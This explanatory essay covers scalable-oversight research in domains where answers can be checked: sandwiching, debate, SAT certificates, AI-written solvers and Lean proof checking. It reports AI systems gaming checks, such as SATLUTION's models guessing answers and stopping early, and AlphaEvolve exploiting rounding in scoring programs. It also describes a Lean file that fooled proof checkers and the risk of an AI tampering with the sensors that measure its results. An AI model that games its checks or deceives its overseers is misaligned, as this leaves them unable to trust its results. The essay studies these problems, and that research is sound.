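# Oversight experiments in domains where AI outperforms people and answers can be checked

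## What an oversight experiment needs, and why checkable domains are candidates

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker supervisor can judge or train an AI system that is better than the supervisor at the task. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater who cannot follow a proof will go by how convincing it looks, and training will then produce convincing proofs, some of them wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets the goal as supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

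The problem continues after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that oversight of a finished model is often one person deciding whether to accept one answer. The person or weaker model who makes that decision is the judge, and the difference in skill between the AI and its judge is the capability gap.

Researchers have proposed many ways to help a judge evaluate answers from a more capable AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Iterated amplification builds the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones. Each method has a plausible argument behind it, but finding out which ones work takes experiments, and the results can be hard to score. Suppose a judge hears a debate about an AI's plan for reforming a tax system and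 accepts the plan. To score that judge, somebody must know whether the plan was good, and if somebody knew, the judge could have asked them. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* concludes that direct study is infeasible on the tasks people care about, because nobody would know whether the AI had met the goal.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this. She urged researchers to work on "narrowly superhuman" models, which were, or could become, better at a particular task than some group of people, though not necessarily the best people in the world. Her main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. The problem was how people who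 knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks like this, which no simple program can score, so she excluded games such as Go.

Her design, sandwiching, uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model by any means except expert help, and the experts then judge the result. For instance, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model, or people who know only English and have a dictionary might try to train a model to translate into French. The weaker group is in the position everybody will be in with a stronger AI, except that here the experts can catch the group's mistakes.

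Bowman and colleagues split the work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. In the outer loop, the experts review the model, and the process starts again with a revised method. The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that outperforms every expert.

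They also ran a small, simplified trial in which participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from a chat assistant. Participants alone averaged 57%, the assistant alone scored 66% at best, and the two together reached 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. These figures come from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth participant who beat the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor never does. The confidence figures may be more instructive than the accuracy figures. The assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, and when their combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

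So a judge's own impression cannot replace an outside verdict. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* shows this more sharply, using a word game modelled on Codenames. The AI gave clues, and a program with a built-in blind spot played the overseer. The researchers then rewarded clues that scored well with this flawed overseer and badly with a flawless one. The true score, which good training had brought to about 3.3, fell by roughly 0.65. The score from the flawed overseer fell by about 0.05, so anyone watching only that score would have noticed almost nothing.

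Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, so it can't be used once the model surpasses them. Cotra discussed this problem in an appendix, using stock-picking as her example. She suggested giving hedge fund analysts and ordinary people the same AI assistance and seeing whether both groups end up training similar models. Agreement would be encouraging, though the groups could both be wrong. She also thought that tools for inspecting a model's inner workings might help. Her third suggestion was to use outcomes in place of expert judgment, by comparing a model trained on the analysts' feedback with one trained using knowledge of which shares rose over the following year. She did not want to rely on outcomes indefinitely, because a capable enough system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

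### A check in place of the experts

The MMLU trial had already done without live experts by scoring participants against an answer key. Bowman and colleagues treated this as a relaxation of the original design. Its drawback is that the experimenters no longer learn how well an expert would have done with the model. People wrote the key, so the experiment is also still limited to answers that people can find. A checker is any program, measurement or procedure that produces the ground truth, the verdict against which the experimenters score the judge. Some checkers avoid the answer key's limit because they can confirm an answer that no expert had found.

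They can do so because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many trials to solve and almost no effort to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. If a machine supplied the factors, nobody would have to trust it, whatever its abilities or intentions. Cryptographers and complexity theorists have studied the general case for decades and have built proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier that the output of a hard computation is correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) connects these systems to AI oversight.

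The asymmetry between solving and checking is easy to overstate. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which people can quickly check. A visitor can see at once that the pages load, but not whether the site leaks passwords to somebody who types a particular string into the login box. Checking becomes hard when it has to cover every possible input, and harder still when the maker had a reason to hide a fault.

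If the judge can run the check, the experiment no longer tests oversight. A judge who can multiply, for example, can check proposed factors without a debate. The experiment therefore needs withheld ground truth, a verdict that neither the judge nor the training process sees until the judge has decided and the experimenters score the experiment. Programming contests have hidden tests. In mathematics, a judge can assess a written proof before anyone puts it through Lean, software that checks formal proofs mechanically. CASP, a blind assessment of protein structure prediction, collects predictions before laboratories release the experimental structures. The judge's ignorance in such cases is partly artificial, as it is in sandwiching, but the experimenters can still score the judge even if the AI is better than every living expert.

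### One experiment from start to finish

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind that used weaker models as judges.

The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. These tasks were hard enough that the AI could make mistakes. Test cases determine whether a program is correct, and a puzzle answer is correct only if it exactly matches a hidden grid. The experiment paired a stronger model with a weaker judge and measured the capability gap by having each solve the tasks alone. The gap could be wide on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. It was modest on code, at 73.7% against 65.2% for one pair of Qwen models.

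The experimenters also needed a mix of right and wrong answers, so they let the stronger model answer honestly and relied on its natural mistakes for the wrong ones. In many earlier experiments, the AI was told to defend a wrong answer half the time. This guarantees wrong answers, but it can make consultancy look worse than it is, because the consultant must argue for answers it would not have given.

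The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the stronger model also argued for its answer. In the debate condition, a critic also took part and could agree or disagree. The experimenters compared the verdicts with the tests and the hidden grids only after the judge had given them.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less for themselves after a critic had spoken. This may explain why debate didn't help there, but with only five pairings it remains a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say. Removing the rebuttals and keeping a single critique made no measurable difference.

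### Two kinds of error

A judge can go wrong in two directions, and one accuracy figure mixes them up. False acceptance means passing a wrong answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. False rejection means refusing a right answer, and its rate is the share of right answers that the judge refuses. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
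|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 54 | 16 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The judge decided 54 + 24 = 78 of the 100 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 78%. It rejected 6 of the 60 correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 10%. It accepted 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 40%, which is poor for a judge relied on to stop errors.

Suppose the AI then improves until 90 of its 100 answers are right, while the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge's accuracy rises to 87%, although the judge is no better than before. A second judge who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, despite a false-acceptance rate of 100%. The better the AI, the higher a judge can score on accuracy by simply agreeing with it. Elasky and colleagues therefore chose a main measure that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong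 ones, instead of accuracy.

False acceptance is also more harmful than false rejection if the verdicts serve as rewards in training. It reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejection roughly unchanged.

False acceptance is the harder rate to measure accurately. It is estimated from 40 wrong answers in the first example, and from only ten after the AI has improved. Even with 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55% because of chance alone.

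### Whether a method favours the truth

A judge's error rate depends on the answers that an AI happens to give. Today's models mostly try to answer ordinary questions correctly, but a future model might not. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) therefore proposed instead to measure how much better an AI does under a given oversight method when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

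They run the method twice on the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p(true). In the other run the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving that one a probability p(false). The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because they come from separate runs. If the difference is positive, an AI trained to be believed would have a reason to be honest. A judge who believes whatever the AI claims gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero, however accurate the AI has been so far.

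The benchmark's first trial used 100 school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as judge. For numerical reasons, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a score equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, which ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge decided alone and 1.23 when it saw one argument from one side. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge was far easier to mislead when it could question the AI than when it decided alone.

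The result is striking, but the experiment was small. The problems were easy enough that the judge did well unaided, so no method could have helped much. The lying AI was an ordinary model instructed to lie, and it may lie less skilfully than a model trained to lie without being caught. The measure also still requires ground truth, because somebody has to know which of the two answers is true.

### Three questions for any domain

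The first question to ask about any domain proposed for such experiments is what its check establishes. Hidden tests show only that a program gives the right output on the tested inputs. A checked formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, which may not be the statement people had in mind. If a checker passes a wrong answer, the experimenters will mark a judge wrong for correctly rejecting it.

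Checking answers also takes money, time and expert labour, which limits how many answers the experimenters can score and so how precisely they can measure false acceptance. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and a commenter on it adds that tasks which are merely expensive to verify deserve separate treatment, since AI will probably automate them much sooner than the rest. An expensive check can still supply ground truth for an experiment if someone funds it.

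The last question is how closely the task resembles the supervision people will need, and checkable domains are at a disadvantage here. Cotra chose fuzzy tasks because they have no simple check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate, amplification and similar proposals work for fuzzy research tasks that are hard to supervise. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result carries over to domains without a programmatic check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method may do well in experiments in checkable domains only because ground truth was available.

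## Solvers and searches whose answers carry their own evidence

An answer is easiest to check when it comes with a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm it. The prime factors in Cook's example are such a certificate.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, to work on the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

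The Jacobian conjecture dates in its general form from 1939, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put it on his list of major problems for the next century. It concerns polynomial maps, which take n complex numbers and return n numbers, each computed from the inputs by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is computed from its partial derivatives and measures how the map stretches or squeezes space around a point. The map is reversible near any point where the determinant is not zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also a polynomial map.

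A single map can refute this. It needs a constant nonzero determinant, and it must send two different inputs to the same output, since no inverse could return that output to both. Alpöge's post gave this map in three variables:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The shared output takes a minute to confirm. At the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

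f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The inputs (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4) also give (−1/4, 0, 0).

The determinant is more tedious if one multiplies out all nine partial derivatives, though a computer algebra program does so at once. A change of variables makes it manageable by hand. Where x is not zero, let s = 1/x, t = y + 1/x and w = f₃. Substituting these into the map and collecting terms leaves

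f₁ = t² + st − wt³

f₂ = 2s + 4t − 3wt²

f₃ = w

With respect to s, t and w, the determinant of this simpler map is t(4 − 6wt) − 2(2t + s − 3wt²) = −2s. The change of variables has determinant x, so by the chain rule the full determinant is −2s · x = −2 wherever x is nonzero. Because the full determinant is a polynomial, it is also −2 where x is zero.

Eliminating s with the same substitution leaves wt³ − 2t² + f₂t − 2f₁ = 0, a cubic equation in t. A cubic usually has three roots, so a typical output comes from three inputs, which explains the collisions.

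Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, says the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly and explains why it was so hard to find. The Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have degree as high as 18, in which case 1,329 of its coefficients must vanish. The map's three polynomials have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find a map for which everything cancels.

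By 21 July, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) had confirmed the derivatives, the determinant and the three inputs using Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. The paper also proves that the map has no polynomial inverse, and that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Other counterexamples soon followed, including four- and five-dimensional ones that were worked out and verified in exact arithmetic in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026).

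Claimed proofs of the conjecture had been much harder to assess. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the well-known 20th-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both proposed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. A reader can miss an error in a long argument, but is very unlikely to miss one in the arithmetic above. Readers could also check the arithmetic without Alpöge's prompts or the model's output, which he had not yet published when Monash Lens covered the result.

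The check does not explain why the result is true. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, remarked that one can check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The search also could only have disproved the conjecture. If the conjecture had been true, the model could have tried maps indefinitely without proving it.

### Evidence for both answers

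Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or not b". It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. Either answer, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, can come with a certificate that lets others check it. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and software, among other things.

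If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can supply a satisfying assignment, which a checker verifies by substituting the values and reading through the clauses once. If the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, it has no assignment to supply. Checking every possible assignment is infeasible, since a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The solver must instead supply a refutation, a series of steps from the clauses to a contradiction.

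Take these four clauses:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

If b is false, clause 1 forces a to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction. So b must be true, and we can add "b" as clause 5. But if b is true, clause 3 forces a to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, which is also a contradiction. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable.

Solvers write refutations in a standard format called DRAT. For this formula, the DRAT file needs only two lines, the clause "b" and the empty clause. The empty clause stands for a contradiction because nothing can satisfy it. For each line, the checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced values, as in the paragraph above. If it reaches a contradiction, it accepts the line and may use the clause to check later lines.

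A line in a DRAT proof can also delete a clause the solver no longer needs, which reduces the checker's work. Or it can add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, provided that the addition cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For instance, a solver can introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a longer expression. The format includes a mechanical test for whether such an addition is safe.

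A DRAT checker still has to work out which clauses force which values, and on a large file that is slow. The LRAT format spares it the search by listing the clauses to use, in order:

| New clause | Clauses to use |
|---|---|
| 5: b | 1, 2 |
| 6: empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

An LRAT checker only follows directions, so it can be a very simple program. It could still contain a bug, which would be worse than a bug in a solver because the checker might accept a bad refutation. Researchers have therefore written LRAT checkers together with formal proofs that the checker accepts a refutation only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A user of such a checker doesn't need to trust the solver, but still has to trust the proof assistant, the compiler, the hardware and the clauses themselves.

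Refutations can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove that the first colouring exists. The DRAT refutation showing that the second does not exist took up almost 200 terabytes, and even the compressed version, from which others could rebuild it, was 68 gigabytes.

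Nobody will ever read that refutation, but a person can read the specification, which states exactly what the checker tests. For this problem the specification is simple, with two clauses for each triple, one forbidding all red and the other all blue. An engineer who verifies a chip has a harder job, because another program translates the chip's design into perhaps millions of clauses. If that translation is wrong, even a valid refutation doesn't show that the chip is correct.

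### Solvers written by AI

Experts have spent decades tuning SAT solvers by hand, and an annual competition ranks the solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave this tuning to AI. Their system, SATLUTION, started from the source code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. One Claude model planned the changes and another edited the code. SATLUTION ran each new version that passed the correctness checks on 400 problems from the same competition and returned the results to the models. Running all 400 problems took about an hour on 800 computing nodes, and the process went through 70 rounds.

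Yu and colleagues then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used to develop them. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up. The comparison looks fair because all the solvers ran on the same machines, but SATLUTION's makers, not the competition's organisers, carried it out. In the official results, on different hardware, the winner and runner-up solved 327 and 321.

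Each new solver version earned credit for speed only if it passed every correctness test. It first had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas. It then ran on a larger set of past competition problems with known answers, where a program substituted every reported assignment into its formula and an external DRAT checker verified every refutation.

The checks caught problems in an early trial of 20 rounds, which the researchers ran without their written rules about correctness and procedure. Seven rounds failed, and eight more produced solvers that performed much worse. Without the rules, the models tried shortcuts such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable, or made edits that accidentally weakened the refutations. A comparison of running times alone would have favoured a solver that guesses, because guessing is very fast. Even in the main run, four versions failed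 validation.

No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. That is reassuring, but it matters less for a SAT solver than for most software. SATLUTION's changes added more than 10,000 lines of code, and tests on old problems cannot guarantee that all of it will work on a new problem. But the solver produces a certificate for each answer, so a user can check the answer without reading the code. If the solver runs out of time, it gives no answer, so the user isn't misled.

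Certificates don't protect the performance score in the same way. Yu and colleagues kept the competition's scoring formula out of the feedback until after round 33 because they feared the models would find odd ways to optimise for it. The choice of score still shaped the result. When the feedback was mainly the number of problems solved, the solvers improved most on unsatisfiable formulas. After Yu and colleagues added the official score and finer timing data, the emphasis moved to satisfiable ones.

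### Searching against a scoring program

Many mathematical problems involve finding the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the largest set of points with a given property. A program can score each candidate, and an AI can search for higher-scoring ones. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind, language models propose changes to a program, a scoring program scores the results, and the language models then build on the better versions.

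In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a collection of experiments with AlphaEvolve. They found that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting weaknesses in their scoring programs. For example, suppose a problem asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so a scoring program might accept distances that agree to high precision. A search could then place many of the corners in almost the same spot. Any corner far away would be at nearly the same distance from all of them, so the program would count them as equidistant, and the polygon would score well without solving the problem.

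A checker can guard against rounding errors by using exact arithmetic, or by tracking the largest possible error and rejecting any candidate that might have passed only because of it. Both take human effort, and someone has to suspect the weakness first. The Jacobian counterexample avoids rounding error because its inputs are fractions and its determinant is an exact identity.

Benchmarks run into similar trouble when they pose unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, criticises two such benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems. Adamczewski and Bloom are promoting a rival benchmark that requires formal proofs, but much of their evidence comes from the criticised benchmarks' own documentation, and FrontierMath: Open Problems belongs to Adamczewski's own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI.

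Some of their objections concern false acceptance. HorizonMath includes problems that ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and it accepts a formula whose value matches many digits of that decimal. A match is good evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) lies within a trillionth of a whole number without being one, so a checker that compared ten decimal places would accept the whole number as its exact value. Checking more digits makes such coincidences rarer, but it doesn't stop a model from copying the digits into its formula. HorizonMath uses a language model to detect copied digits and formulas that hide a numerical calculation. Its ground truth therefore depends partly on a model's judgment, which is awkward for an oversight experiment meant to measure how reliable such judgments are.

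Checkers can also reject correct answers. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a hand-written checker for each problem, and in July 2026 it dropped two problems because their checkers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

These checkers also cannot confirm that an object does not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. If an AI fails on one of the benchmark's problems, nobody can tell whether it missed a solution or none exists. Adamczewski and Bloom's broadest complaint is that a benchmark built on checkable objects has to leave out most open problems, because they require a proof of a general statement.

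### What a judge could do here

The Jacobian counterexample would make a poor oversight experiment, even though the capability gap is very large, since mathematicians had failed to settle the question for decades. A judge with a computer algebra program would always accept this map and reject a faulty one, so debate, consultancy and no help at all would produce the same perfect score.

Experimenters could withhold the certificate, show the judge only a SAT formula, the AI's answer and an argument for it, and run the checker after the verdict. SAT is practical for this because a program can generate unlimited formulas of any size. Experimenters could therefore test the judge on thousands of wrong answers and measure precisely how often the judge accepts them.

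A debate over whether such a formula is satisfiable would be lopsided. If it is satisfiable, the debater on that side can win by showing an assignment that satisfies it. A debater who truthfully defends "unsatisfiable" may have no short proof to show. The judge could often be right by answering "unsatisfiable" whenever no assignment is shown, but this rule works only while the AI can find assignments and does not withhold them. Forbidding the debaters to show assignments would make the rule useless, but it would also remove the most natural way for an honest debater to win, and if the clauses are random, there may be little else to argue about.

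A more promising task is to judge whether a high score is genuine. In the imagined polygon problem, the judge would see the polygon and its score from the forgiving program, perhaps with arguments for and against, and decide whether the polygon solves the problem. The experimenters would withhold the result from an exact checker and use it as ground truth. The search would supply wrong answers without anyone telling the AI to deceive, and the judge would face a common problem in supervision, a good score that may not reflect a good answer. The experimenters would still have to anticipate the exploits well enough for the exact checker to catch them, because an exploit that fooled both programs would count as a right answer.

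## Formal proofs checked by Lean

When no single map or colouring can settle an open problem, the certificate is a formal proof, which spells out every step in a language strict enough for a program to check. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people and AI systems write formal statements and proofs. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

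### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type of natural numbers. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. Many programming languages use a similar check to stop a programmer from adding a number to a name.

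Take the theorem that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

In the first line, p and q are propositions, h is an assumed proof of "p and q", and the goal is "q and p". The second line is the proof. `h.right` is the part of h that proves q, and `h.left` is the part that proves p. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both.

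The kernel, the small core of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, works through the term like this:

1. By assumption, h has type p ∧ q.
2. So `h.right` has type q, and `h.left` has type p.
3. Given a proof of q and then a proof of p, `And.intro` produces a term of type q ∧ p.
4. That type is the goal, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the term would have type p ∧ q. The kernel would reject it as a proof of q ∧ p, although any reader can see that the two statements are equivalent.

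Comparing types can also take calculation. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 has a one-word proof, `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself. The kernel computes 2 + 2, finds 4 on both sides and accepts the proof. Larger proofs need far more computing, so the kernel contains special code for big numbers and stores the results of earlier comparisons. These shortcuts make it faster, but they also add code that could contain bugs.

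Most people call tactics, which are programs that search for a suitable term, instead of writing terms by hand. An AI prover writes long sequences of these calls. Neither the tactics nor the AI has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the resulting term.

### Missing proofs and added axioms

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorems it states, because Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives a warning. Mathematicians use `sorry` to sketch a long argument before they fill in the details.

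An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, to the three that come with Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes those three, which are known to be consistent. An author could, for example, declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and then "prove" it in one line. Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses and counts `sorry` as one, so a single command reveals both tricks.

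That command is enough if the author is honest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. A malicious file can do harm because a Lean file is also a program, and its code runs while Lean reads it. The file can define new tactics, change Lean's notation or write to the disk. In everyday use, its code runs in the same process as the kernel, so hostile code can tamper with the data the kernel is about to check.

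In January, Hanson (2026) posted *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem by placing a malformed number in the kernel's memory. The list of axioms looked normal, and two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, passed the file. Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, did not pass it, because Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which did not preserve the malformed number. In the same discussion, Henrik Böving, who worked on Comparator, described everyday Lean as a fast path that assumes a well-intentioned user. He said it has severe weaknesses against an adversary, which are probably very hard to fix.

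### Comparator and the independent kernels

Comparator starts from two files, a trusted one with the statement and an untrusted one with the submitted proof. It compiles each in a sandbox, which limits what the code can touch. It then checks that the statement and every definition it depends on are identical in both files. Otherwise a prover could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about primes became trivial. Comparator also rejects any axiom beyond the three standard ones, then runs the whole proof through the kernel from scratch.

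As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The user must also decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, which no checker can do.

The official kernel is a C++ program and can have bugs like any other. Several programmers have written their own kernels, so a cautious user can require a proof to pass two or more. Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, is the main one. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself.

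The Lean Kernel Arena compares such programs on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of others, written in languages including COBOL and TeX. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, but nine other entries accepted between one and six of them. A perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds because some of the tests closely resemble faults that people had found over the summer, and the official kernel would have failed those tests before its developers fixed it.

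### How strong the provers are

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a language model with Lean. The model proposed proof steps, Lean checked them, and training reinforced the steps that led to accepted proofs. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours.

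Two years later, provers had moved on to open problems, many of them posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, tried 353 formalised Erdős statements and resolved nine. Those nine belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved, because some of the statements were variants or parts of the original problems.

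Their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is meant to be stricter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced it on 1 September. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures he considered the most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it.

An AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 to spend and 72 hours to work. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, Mathlib, a computer algebra system and a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, and Comparator accepts or rejects the proof.

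A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts outside the official protocol, some with larger budgets, and these brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
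| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's proof shows that no such fraction exists.

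Astra found this disproof during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score after recalculating the costs and finding that it was over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices during the run, so the budget meter used those of an older model, and attempts that appeared to cost $300 actually cost up to $572.

The benchmark's 3% was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI that month. The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it, for instance when the argument uses a standard result that Mathlib lacks.

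Lean checked Astra's proofs before anyone had properly understood them. Bloom wrote informal explanations of the five solutions but regards them as placeholders until experts have studied the arguments in full.

### The faults of 2026

A kernel fault is most dangerous when it allows a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof, because every statement and its negation follow from False. In the summer of 2026, researchers reported five faults of this kind in quick succession, most of them with the help of AI.

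Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July and played down the danger. Only hostile code running in the kernel's own process could exploit the fault, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The fault did not affect Comparator.

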